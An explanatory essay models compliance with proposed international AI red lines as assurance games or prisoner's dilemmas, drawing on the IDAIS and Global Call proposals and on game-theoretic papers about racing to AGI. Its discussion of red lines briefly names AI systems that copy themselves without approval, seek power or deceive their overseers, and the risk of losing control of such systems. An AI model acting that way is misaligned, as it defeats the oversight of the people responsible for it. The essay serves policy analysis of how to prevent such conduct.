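# Assurance Games and Prisoner's Dilemmas as Models of Compliance with AI Red Lines

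## Red lines and the two games

AI red lines are proposed international prohibitions on certain behaviours and uses of artificial intelligence. The usual examples are systems that copy themselves without permission, help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, or deceive the people responsible for them. Unlike an ordinary safety rule, a red line holds whatever the benefits of crossing it, so neither profit nor military advantage justifies a violation. But a company or government that has accepted a prohibition may later find that it would gain by breaking it, which raises the question of whether an agreement on red lines could last without a way to punish violators.

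Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two models that give opposite answers about whether an agreement on red lines can hold without punishment. In an *assurance game*, each party prefers to comply once it expects the others to comply, so the agreement can hold without penalties. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each party does better by crossing a red line whatever the others do, so the agreement needs penalties.

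### The proposals and their wording

Scientists produced an early joint list of red lines at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. The meeting was part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that brings together Chinese and Western scientists. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) states that no AI system should replicate or improve itself autonomously, seek power, assist weapon development, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its overseers. On the second day, the scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

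Eighteen months later, on 22 September 2025, the journalist and Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) at the United Nations. Two civil-society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign. More than 300 prominent people, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, and over 90 organisations have now signed the call. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026, "with robust enforcement mechanisms".

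The campaign does not endorse any particular red line. Its organisers give examples and leave the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. The examples are still similar enough to the Beijing list to compare the two, and small differences in wording change what a party would have to give up.

The two texts nearly agree on self-replication. The Beijing scientists ruled out any system that can "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", and their line covers new systems of similar or greater ability as well as exact copies. The Call's example would forbid anyone to develop or deploy systems capable of "replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". On a strict reading, a laboratory that explicitly permits a model to train its successor without helping it satisfies the Call, because a human authorised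 the work, but breaks the Beijing line, which also requires human assistance.

*Weapons uplift* is help from an AI system that makes someone more able to build or use a weapon of mass destruction. The Beijing text sets a threshold by stating that no system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". The Call's example has no threshold and covers any system that would "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction". However, it forbids only deployment, so a company could build such a system, keep it in-house and still comply. Both texts also rule out violations of the existing conventions on biological and chemical weapons.

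The two red lines on deception address different problems. The Beijing scientists were worried about a system that could "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand its likelihood or capability" of crossing the other four lines. Their prohibition helps enforce the other four, because a regulator cannot tell who is complying if a model can fool it about the model's abilities. The Call's example concerns the general public, and would ban systems that "deceive users into believing they are interacting with a human" without disclosing that they are AI. An agreement could include either line without the other.

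*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, distinguishes prohibitions on uses from prohibitions on behaviours. A prohibition on a use restricts people, so nobody may direct a system to impersonate someone even if it is able to. Prohibiting a behaviour means the system must be designed not to do it, even when a user instructs it to or tries to trick it. For these behaviours, the article puts the burden of proof on developers before deployment, arguing that fines after the fact cannot deter an irreversible loss of control. It also concedes that the developers of many current language models probably could not supply the proof. This complicates any simple model of compliance, because a developer might intend to keep to a red line and cross it anyway.

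Experts have not settled the details either. In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries met in London to discuss candidate red lines. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, which records the session, describes the resulting lines as ideas with notable support but not full consensus. The participants did consider US-China coordination a prerequisite for any universal red line on loss of control, a category in which they included self-replication and hidden objectives.

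### Legal standing in December 2026

Neither the Beijing statement, a declaration by scientists, nor the Call, an open letter, is binding. In early December 2026, weeks before the Call's deadline, no international treaty contains the three prohibitions. Some related rules exist. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which all 193 member states adopted, opposes social scoring and mass surveillance. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI has been open for signature since September 2024, and the EU's AI Act bans a category of uses. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading developers made a voluntary pledge to define levels of risk that they would treat as intolerable.

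The organisers of the Call had hoped that the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, would produce a list of clear and verifiable red lines. UN Secretary-General António Guterres named red lines as one of four priorities there, according to the sustainable-development institute IISD. Delegations from 163 countries attended. The Dialogue produced a summary by the co-chairs. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* highlights themes from it that are mostly about capacity, unequal access and human rights. The next Dialogue is due in May 2027.

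The United States and China, the states that would matter most, have stayed outside the broader efforts and preferred to deal with each other directly. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and asked UN members to consider a new body to verify compliance, but neither the United States nor China signed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). That same month, the two agreed to hold talks on superintelligence (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and to open a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained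 how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November Guterres was still urging governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, which implies that none existed. For now, then, whether red lines would hold is a question about an agreement that nobody has made, and that is one reason people use models to study it.

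### Two payoff tables

Take two parties, A and B. They might be states or they might be developers. Each has to choose whether to *comply* with a red line or to *cross* it, without knowing what the other will choose. That gives four possible outcomes, and a *payoff* is a number that shows how highly a party ranks an outcome. Game theorists use four letters for one party's payoffs:

- R ("reward") if both comply
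- S ("sucker's payoff") if it complies alone
- T ("temptation") if it crosses alone
- P ("punishment") if both cross

Calling P the "punishment" payoff can be misleading in a discussion of enforcement. P is the payoff a party gets when everybody crosses the red line, and nobody has to impose it.

A payoff includes everything the party cares about, such as revenue, military position, the chance of a catastrophe and any moral scruples. The numbers in both tables below therefore already reflect governments' concern for safety as well as advantage. For now, only the order of the numbers matters, not their size.

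An *equilibrium* is a pair of choices in which neither party can do better by changing only its own choice. One finds the equilibria by checking each cell to see whether either party would gain by switching.

A prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two suspects, each of whom can get a lighter sentence by testifying against the other. Its payoffs run T above R above P above S. With R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 2, and with A's payoff first in each cell, the table looks like this:

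| Prisoner's dilemma | B complies | B crosses |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A crosses** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the top left cell, both parties comply and each gets 3. Either party could get 4 by crossing the red line while the other complies, so both have a reason to switch. In the top right, A complies alone and gets 0, but would get 2 by crossing as well. The bottom left is the same with the parties exchanged. In the bottom right, both cross and each gets 2. Neither switches, because a party that complied alone would get 0. This is the only equilibrium, and both parties prefer the top left.

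Now set R = 4 and T = 3, and leave S and P as they were:

| Assurance game | B complies | B crosses |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A crosses** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the top-left cell, each party gets 4 and would get only 3 by crossing alone, so joint compliance is now an equilibrium. In the top right, A gets 0 but could get 2 by crossing, while B gets 3 but could get 4 by complying. Either party would gain by switching alone, so this cell is not an equilibrium, and neither is the bottom left, where the roles are reversed. The bottom right is unchanged. Each party gets 2 there and would still get 0 by complying alone, so joint crossing remains an equilibrium.

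The two tables differ only in the order of T and R, and this difference adds a second equilibrium. An assurance game is any game with R above T, P above S and R above P. Each party wants to do whatever the other will do, and both prefer mutual compliance to mutual violation.

The assurance game is also called a trust dilemma or a *stag hunt*, after a passage in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). Rousseau imagines hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. If a hare runs past one of them, that hunter will chase it, and the others will lose the stag. In the modern version, a share of the stag is worth more than a hare, so a hunter leaves only for fear that another hunter will leave first.

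Two other preference orderings come up in arguments about AI. In a *harmony game*, each party does best by complying whatever the other does, so no agreement is needed. In *deadlock*, each party does best by crossing the red line whatever the other does, and both prefer joint crossing to joint compliance, so neither would gain from an agreement to comply.

The parties need not have the same payoffs. Suppose A ranks the outcomes as in the prisoner's dilemma and B ranks them as in the assurance game. A will cross whatever B does. B can work this out and crosses too, because crossing gives it 2 and complying alone gives it 0. Joint crossing is the only equilibrium, even though B would comply if A did. Showing that one government has assurance-game preferences therefore settles very little about whether the two will comply until the other's preferences are known.

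### What "self-enforcing" means

An agreement is *self-enforcing* if each party wants to keep it, even without outside punishment, as long as it expects the others to. Joint compliance is self-enforcing in the second table but not in the first.

A self-enforcing agreement may never come about, because joint crossing is also an equilibrium of the assurance game, and parties who start there can stay there. The agreement may also break down if the parties doubt each other. A party that complies risks getting 0, whereas one that crosses is sure of at least 2, which with these numbers makes joint crossing *risk-dominant*, the safer equilibrium to play when one is unsure of the other side. The parties may therefore still need *verification*, the means by which they check on each other, because each needs a reason to expect that the others are complying.

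Common knowledge and focal points help to explain where assurance that others will comply might come from. A fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. A *focal point* is a solution that parties converge on because it stands out to all of them. A flat prohibition may stand out in this way, whereas a rule allowing "only a little" would start an argument about how much. Someone who believes that compliance with red lines is an assurance game will tend to value a public international agreement chiefly for supplying common knowledge and a focal point.

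### Why the diagnosis matters

In an assurance game, the remedy is to give A good reason to expect that B will comply, through measures such as inspections, exchanges of information and public commitments. The same measures don't help in a prisoner's dilemma, and may even make crossing more tempting, because A can get 4 by crossing if it is certain that B will comply, but only 2 if it expects B to cross.

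A prisoner's dilemma calls for *enforcement*, which means penalties or rewards that change the payoff of crossing. Suppose that some authority imposes a penalty of *f* on every crossing in the first table. Crossing alone is now worth 4 − *f* and joint crossing 2 − *f*, while R and S stay at 3 and 0. The effect depends on the size of *f*:

- Below 1, crossing still pays whatever the other party does, and the prisoner's dilemma survives.
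- Between 1 and 2, crossing alone is worth less than joint compliance, but complying alone is still the worst outcome. The game has become an assurance game.
- Above 2, complying is best whatever the other party does, and the game is a harmony game.

Penalties therefore needn't secure compliance alone, because a moderate penalty can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, where reassurance can help. If the authority catches only half of all crossings, the penalty has to be twice as large to have the same average effect. The parties can also enforce a red line without an outside authority. If they face the same choice repeatedly, each can threaten to respond to a crossing by crossing the line too, and the prospect of that loss may deter both.

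The Beijing scientists asked for both transparency and penalties. They wanted governments to register the largest models and training runs, so that each side would know something about what the other is doing. They also wanted access to global markets to depend on meeting the agreed standards, which would penalize violations.

The Call's organisers also reason in both ways. When they argue that an agreement is feasible, they write that even rival governments share an interest in avoiding disasters that would cross borders, and they describe cooperation against such threats as "the most rational form of national self-interest". This reasoning suggests an assurance game. On enforcement, they warn of a "race to the bottom" in which companies move to the laxest jurisdiction, and they want severe penalties and an inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. This sounds much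 more like a prisoner's dilemma. The two arguments can be consistent, since states might be playing an assurance game while the companies inside them play a prisoner's dilemma, but the organisers do not say so.

Some of the experts who met in London were less hopeful about states as well. They expected governments and companies to seek national security exemptions from red lines and to argue that winning the AI race against adversaries such as China is in everyone's interest. Anyone who sincerely holds that view prefers T to R.

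## The case that crossing pays and red lines need enforcement

People who expect red lines to fail without penalties usually argue that whoever crosses a line keeps the gain, while the danger falls on everyone. A country that holds back still faces the danger from its rival's system, and it also gives up the gain to that rival. An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, applies this reasoning to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work a person can. It argues that Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe and will race anyway, because the alternative is "guaranteed defeat and the loss of sovereignty".

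Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized the argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. *What if we just didn't build AGI*, a critical forum post, describes the series as a Cold War story in which the free world must win, and says Aschenbrenner is fairly sure that superhuman AI can be controlled. That confidence affects the payoffs, because someone who expects to solve the safety problem gives the danger little weight and mostly compares winning with losing.

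US officials have made the same comparison. David Sacks, speaking as President Trump's AI czar, said that no American should accept "a world in which China could outcompete us in AI", according to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*. Anyone who thinks this way ranks T above R, because winning is worth more than a shared pause, and P above S, because losing the race is the worst result.

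### Why a greater danger may not slow the race

One might expect a large enough catastrophe to change this ranking. The finance scholar David Tan argues that it need not. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two countries competing to deploy AGI. The country that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. The model needs four quantities:

- V, the value of AGI if it turns out to be safe
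- I, the cost of deploying it
- π, the chance that it is safe
- C, the cost of a catastrophe to each country if it is not safe

If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

- Leader: πV − (1 − π)C − I
- Follower: −(1 − π)C

The follower gets none of the prize but suffers the whole catastrophe. The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large C is.

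Whether deployment is worth the risk at all is a separate question. The leader's payoff is positive only if πV − I is greater than (1 − π)C. Tan uses the name "suicide region" for the cases where leading beats following but still has a negative expected payoff:

0 < πV − I < (1 − π)C

Suppose that AGI has an even chance of being safe, that deployment costs 10, that a catastrophe would cost each country 100, and that safe AGI is worth 60 to the country that deploys it first. That country, the leader, can expect −30, and the follower −50. A country that is sure its rival is about to deploy will therefore deploy first, even at an expected loss. With the other figures fixed, this holds whenever the value of safe AGI, V, is between 20 and 120. If the cost of a catastrophe doubles to 200, the range widens to between 20 and 220, so a worse catastrophe adds to the cases in which countries deploy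 at an expected loss.

Under nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so the harm of nuclear war lowers only the payoff of striking. The writer Hunter Ash, whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes in order to disagree, makes the related point that a state can build nuclear weapons without using them, but for people who fear AGI, building it and "firing" it are the same act.

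Mistrust strengthens the incentive to deploy first. Suppose a country gives its own system a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 30 percent. Deploying first then appears to reduce the risk of catastrophe, which adds C × (0.5 − 0.3), or 20, to the advantage of leading. That is more than the cost of deployment, so the country would want to deploy first even if AGI had no economic value. The more it fears a catastrophe, the stronger this motive becomes. Tan also doubts that a limited disaster would slow the race, unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

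The model is limited, however, because it takes the rival's racing as given, whereas a red line is supposed to stop both sides. If neither country deploys, each gets roughly 0. When V is 60, that is better than the −30 from leading, so R is above T. If both rush and each is equally likely to be first, each can expect −40, which is better than the follower's −50, so P is above S and the game is an assurance game. It becomes a prisoner's dilemma only when V rises above 120, where deploying alone beats joint restraint. So within the suicide region, countries race because they expect each other to, and a credible agreement could in principle stop them. Tan acknowledges the difference in timing, contrasting the model with RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, in which countries choose before the race has begun.

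The result also depends on how much of the value the winner takes. If the follower keeps 30 percent, V has to reach 50 rather than 20 before leading beats following, and if the two split the value equally, leading never beats following. A RAND report on early leads in AGI describes one view that such leads tend to erode as rivals invest and imitate. And many actions that a red line would forbid, such as deceiving users, don't offer anything like world dominance.

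Rational parties race at an expected loss in other models as well. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is less pessimistic about whether danger can restrain rivals. Root first models a single round between the United States and China. Both economies would grow fastest if the two cooperated, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated rounds and the option of a preemptive strike, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. The outlook improves only when Root includes risks that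 accumulate, such as misuse, proliferation and AI systems with goals their makers did not intend. These risks could create conditions for the two countries to cooperate on nonproliferation.

### Why a good compliance record may prove little

*Coordination and collaboration* (Stein, 1982) argues that whether an agreement between states needs enforcement depends on which of two kinds of problem it addresses. In a coordination problem, states mainly want to avoid a clash, as when they allocate radio frequencies. Once they have settled on a rule, a state that breaks it hurts itself, so the rule is self-enforcing. In a collaboration problem, of which the prisoner's dilemma is the standard case, each state gains by cheating, so the agreement needs monitoring and enforcement.

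Stein called a rule self-enforcing only if breaking it immediately leaves the violator worse off, however others respond. A red line that holds because each side fears retaliation would fail this test. Stein also considered the mixed case in which one state wants to cheat whatever happens and the other would comply if its partner did. An agreement between them has to restrain the first and reassure the second, so the two may need different obligations.

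Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, warned against treating every failure of cooperation as a prisoner's dilemma, because coordination problems have very different properties. But Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, reads this early work as implying that situations like the prisoner's dilemma are more common and more fundamental in world politics.

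The obvious objection is that states keep most of their treaties even though few treaties carry serious penalties. The legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes, among others, concluded that violations mostly come from vague wording, lack of capacity, or unexpected social and economic change. They recommended clearer procedures, technical help and openness instead of punishment.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply with a story about a school board member who finds that orchestras make no more mistakes in a district that cut rehearsals than in one that didn't, and decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music. Governments also choose which treaties to negotiate, and they seldom spend years on one they expect others to break. High compliance may therefore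 mean only that the treaties require little.

To allow for this, Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's *depth*, or how much it changes what states would have done without it. In their model of a trade agreement, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent survives if each country answers a violation with two periods of high tariffs. Deeper cuts need longer punishments because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

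The historical record partly supports Downs and colleagues. The SALT I interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. Trade rules, by contrast, gained stronger penalties as they became more demanding. The Washington naval treaty of the 1920s set ambitious limits, and its members broke them repeatedly. Japan's battleship Yamato was 95 percent heavier than announced. The later START cuts in nuclear arsenals are harder to explain, because they were large and had little enforcement. Downs and colleagues respond that the Soviet political system was collapsing, which makes its earlier behaviour a poor baseline.

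If nobody yet has much to gain by crossing an AI red line, a clean record is weak evidence that people will respect the line once crossing it would benefit them.

### How large the penalty has to be

With the earlier prisoner's dilemma payoffs (R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 2), a penalty that follows every crossing must exceed T − R, or 1, to produce an assurance game, and P − S, or 2, to make complying always best. If inspectors catch a crossing only with probability *d*, and the penalty is F, the expected penalty *d*F must exceed the same thresholds.

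The required penalty rises quickly as detection gets worse:

| Chance of detection | F for an assurance game | F to make complying always best |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | above 1 | above 2 |
| 50% | above 2 | above 4 |
| 10% | above 10 | above 20 |

The required penalty also rises with the prize. If crossing alone is worth 13 instead of 4, because the winner gains a lasting advantage, the expected penalty has to exceed 10 for joint compliance to hold. With a penalty of 5, crossing alone would still be worth 8, against 3 for joint compliance, but joint crossing would be worth −3, against 0 for complying alone. Each party would want to cross if the other complied and to comply if the other crossed. This is a game of *chicken*, not an assurance game, and its likely result is a contest over who gives way. A moderate penalty can therefore make reassurance workable when the prize is modest, but not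 when the winner takes nearly everything.

According to Downs and colleagues, a punishment must be at least as large as the violator's potential gain, whether or not that seems fair. The size of the harm doesn't affect this calculation.

### Who could punish a great power

A red line on frontier AI would have to bind major powers such as the United States and China, but no higher authority can penalize them for crossing it. Abram and Antonia Chayes observed that sanctions work best against weak and economically vulnerable countries, and that only major powers can impose them unilaterally.

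Tan proposes collecting the money in advance. Before deploying AGI, a developer would deposit a large sum with an independent custodian, and it would forfeit the deposit if it deployed without a safety certificate. This avoids having to collect a fine after a catastrophe, or after a victory that has made the winner too powerful to punish. But to make the leader wait as long as the two countries' joint interest requires, the liability would have to be 2C, twice the cost of the catastrophe to each country. Tan concedes that no company or state could post that much. Smaller deposits would still discourage some deployments, but a leader that expected total dominance might choose to forfeit the money.

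Rivals could punish violations themselves. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence in which states answer any aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. Root treats sabotage as the poor outcome of a prisoner's dilemma, but here it is the penalty that deters each side from making such a bid. This form of deterrence would require no world authority, but a state would have to attack a nuclear-armed rival's AI projects or convince the rival that it would. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war.

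Domestic law is a less dangerous way to enforce red lines. A government can fine its own companies or close their data centres without any foreign state's help. This works if the companies are tempted to cross a red line and their government wants to stop them, but it fails if the government itself wants the gains from crossing.

### Trade restrictions and the Montreal Protocol

Trade restrictions are another kind of penalty. The leading example is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members threatened to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. According to *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action*, the trade rules stopped industries from moving to a non-member country while still selling to members. The organisers of the Global Call fear that AI companies could relocate in the same way.

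The economist Scott Barrett has developed the theory behind such treaties. *Earth stewardship*, which draws on Barrett's work, explains that a country is less tempted to defect if it prefers to do its part once most others have committed. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes a coordination problem with several equilibria, some of them better for everyone. *Earth stewardship* credits the threat of trade restrictions with part of the Montreal Protocol's success.

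The two-party table shows why trade has this effect. Suppose a country that complies restricts trade with one that crosses, which lowers the crosser's payoff by *g*. Crossing alone is then worth 4 − *g*, but joint crossing is still worth 2, because nobody is left to impose the restriction. Once *g* exceeds 1, the game is an assurance game, and it remains one however large *g* becomes. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) also concludes that linking trade to a shared benefit such as a stable climate creates, at best, a coordination game. Even a severe trade penalty therefore works only if enough countries start complying.

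Scholars dispute how much the threat of trade penalties achieved in the ozone case. Downs and colleagues regard the Montreal Protocol as shallow. They point out that most of the emissions cuts came before ratification, and quote a 1994 paper in which Barrett himself doubted that the treaty had greatly increased global net benefits. Substitutes for the chemicals were available, and for most countries the expected benefits of acting exceeded the costs. The trade threat could still have mattered. Influential states had reasons to cut emissions anyway, and the threat gave more reluctant countries a reason to join them.

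An AI treaty would face a harder version of the problem. A country can escape a treaty's penalties by never signing it, and Barrett (1998) argues that the real constraint on cooperation is deterring such free riders, rather than making members comply. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, adds that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. Cutting off trade with the United States or China would be very expensive for everyone else, so either country might doubt the threat. Even a country that believed the threat might accept the loss of trade if it expected AGI to bring lasting dominance.

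A treaty can also reduce the gain from crossing instead of adding a penalty. Barrett's *International Environmental Cooperation in the 21st Century* gives the example of the 1911 North Pacific fur seal treaty, which banned sealing at sea, redistributed the catch, and enforced participation and compliance. Tan proposes a similar measure for AGI, a *windfall clause* that guarantees the follower part of the winner's gains. In the example where each country would lose 100 in a catastrophe, the follower's share would have to be about 45 percent of AGI's value for the leader to wait as long as is best for the two countries combined. But the follower would receive its share only after the leader had won, and a leader with the dominance that Tan describes could refuse to pay.

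## The case that shared danger makes restraint self-enforcing

Penalties matter less if crossing a red line is likely to ruin the party that crosses it. A government that expects an uncontrolled AI system to destroy its own country along with its rival's has no reason to build the system while the rival holds back. Its payoff from crossing the line alone (T) is lower than its payoff from mutual restraint (R), so it faces an assurance game even without the threat of fines, trade bans or sabotage.

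Most people who make this argument are thinking of a race to build AGI or *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task. The argument applies to a particular red line only if crossing that line endangers whoever crosses it. It is easier to argue that self-replicating AI meets this condition than that a chatbot posing as a human does.

### The stag hunt between states

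The idea predates the debate about AI. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) applied Rousseau's stag hunt to armaments. In this version, every state's first choice is for all to disarm. Its second choice is to be armed while the others are not, its third is an arms race with a high risk of war, and its last is to be disarmed while the others are armed. A state with these preferences arms only out of fear. Jervis noted that in a prisoner's dilemma it would also have an offensive motive, because it would gain by exploiting a partner that kept its word.

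Governments can overlook the best outcome. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum covered the cases in which only Britain built a line, only Russia did, or both did, and it favoured building. It left out the case in which neither built, which Jervis says strongly biased the analysis.

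The risk of extinction from a race to AGI is fixed only if the rival is going to race anyway. Some arguments for racing, including Tan's, also leave out this condition. The Lowy Institute article calls the risk a "cost of doing business" that a rational state will ignore.

Jervis listed what makes cooperation more likely: a higher R or S, a lower T or P, or more confidence that the other side will cooperate. The danger of losing control of AI lowers T and P. However, Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited drove states most strongly, and that fear depends on S, the payoff from cooperating when the other side defects. When American officials debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, its opponents believed that the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while its advocates thought that a Soviet lead would make catastrophe "all but certain". Opponents and advocates could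 have agreed on how dangerous the bomb was and still disagreed about the programme.

### Three dangers of a race

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from two premises held by people who want the United States to race to build superintelligence. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, strong enough to defeat even a nuclear deterrent. The second is that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Without defending these premises, Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts them should expect racing to endanger the state that does it, for three reasons.

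The first danger is war, because a nuclear power that saw its rival nearing a decisive advantage would have reason to attack the rival's data centres and chip factories before it was too late. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. The racing state could escape this danger if its rival did not understand what superintelligence meant, but then there would be no race. It could try to keep the project secret, but that is unlikely to work at the necessary scale. The rival might also choose not to attack because it expected to win, but that requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety. Better security against spies would not help much, since a rival that cannot steal the technology has more reason to attack.

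The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that it would be more likely and more harmful if AI could give a state a decisive advantage. A system that could overpower the armies of the great powers could also overpower the army of the state that built it. For a state to gain a decisive lead, its AI would also have to improve extremely fast, because otherwise rivals would keep up or intervene. Its developers would then have little time to replace methods of control that had stopped working.

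The third danger is concentration of power. The company, project leader or security agency that controlled a superintelligent system would have a decisive advantage over the rest of its country, which would make a coup much easier. An American victory could therefore end the liberal democracy that Americans had raced to protect.

Not all of these dangers make restraint self-enforcing. The danger of war depends on the rival's response, so it is a form of enforcement, similar to the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. It therefore fails Stein's test for a self-enforcing rule. Concentrated power threatens a country but may suit the few people who would hold it. Loss of control is different because it would harm the violator, including its leaders, even if no other state reacted.

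Katzke and Futerman summarize the situation with the payoffs R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. (Their printed table matches these payoffs only if the column party's payoff comes first. Read in the usual order, it would be a harmony game.) A state that believes its rival will comply with probability *p* can expect 10*p* from complying and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from crossing, so complying is better once *p* exceeds 1/9, or about 11 percent. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and that a treaty would probably not need enforcement. They add that the prospect of conflict "may be enforcement enough", conceding that some of the restraint would come from fear of the other side.

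Another of their examples implies a much stricter standard. In this example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as loss of control. Building is then the safer choice for a state that cares only about survival. Such a state would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent confident that China would not build superintelligence.

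Both examples are assurance games. They require different levels of confidence that the other side will comply because complying alone is only slightly worse than a mutual race in the first example but means certain ruin in the second. So shared danger can remove the temptation to cheat when the other side complies, but each side may still need to be nearly certain that the other will comply.

Neither example requires states to be altruistic. Katzke and Futerman cite the physicist Arthur Compton's remark that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity with the first atomic test. A state with Compton's preferences would comply whatever its rival did. Their argument needs only the weaker claim that each state would rather have no superintelligence than build one itself, if it could trust the other to hold back too.

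### Danger and the gains from cooperation

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with the prisoner's dilemma that they attribute to supporters of racing, then change one payoff at a time until it becomes an assurance game. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes.

| Stage of the argument | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters' view of the race | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
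| Racing is more dangerous than they think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Borderline |
| Cooperation brings further gains | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Assurance game |

The first change reflects a wide range of dangers. AI systems with the wrong goals might seize power, but people could also misuse obedient systems, or competition could lead them to gradually hand control to machines. Smaller disruptions could add up to a collapse, and states might fight a preventive war. Technical work on making AI follow its designers' intentions directly addresses only the first of these dangers. Racing also hampers that work, because if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study and use the systems at each level of ability before more capable ones replace them.

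For the second change, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner would dominate everyone else. Perhaps no single advance would be decisive, and rivals could steal the leading model or sabotage its developer. For the final change, they add the benefits of cooperation, such as joint safety research and a lower risk of military escalation.

In this sequence, danger alone does not turn the dilemma into an assurance game. Lowering P from 2 to 1 leaves T above R, so each side would still cross if it expected the other to comply. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum understate the effect of the danger, because they subtract it from the payoffs only when both sides race. A country that raced alone could lose control of its system too, which would lower T. They also set aside the possibility that human extinction would be much worse than domination by a rival.

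The last stage is more open to doubt. R rises to 5 partly because cooperation, and perhaps deterrence, has already reduced the risks, so the assurance game depends to some extent on the success of the agreement it is supposed to explain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that an agreement on AGI would need very strong enforcement. They take no position on whether a state should race against an opponent that is certain to race, but they argue that no opponent is certain to, and that a state makes its opponent more likely to race by racing itself. This is a good reason not to start a race, but it helps less when a rival has already started one.

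Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, also describe AI competition as a stag hunt, but they argue mainly from the gains of cooperation. Countries that cooperate can share the benefits of commercial development and avoid harmful mistakes, such as escalation by a state that overestimates the threat from the other side. Yet both parties would also gain from cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. The game is an assurance game only if each country gains more from mutual compliance than from crossing a red line while the other complies.

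An article in Lawfare argues that the closer a contest for powerful military technology becomes, the more sense a truce makes, because the two superpowers could then obtain transformative AI at about the same time and preserve the balance of power. This supports an agreement to keep pace with each other more than it supports a red line, which would stop both from building certain systems at all.

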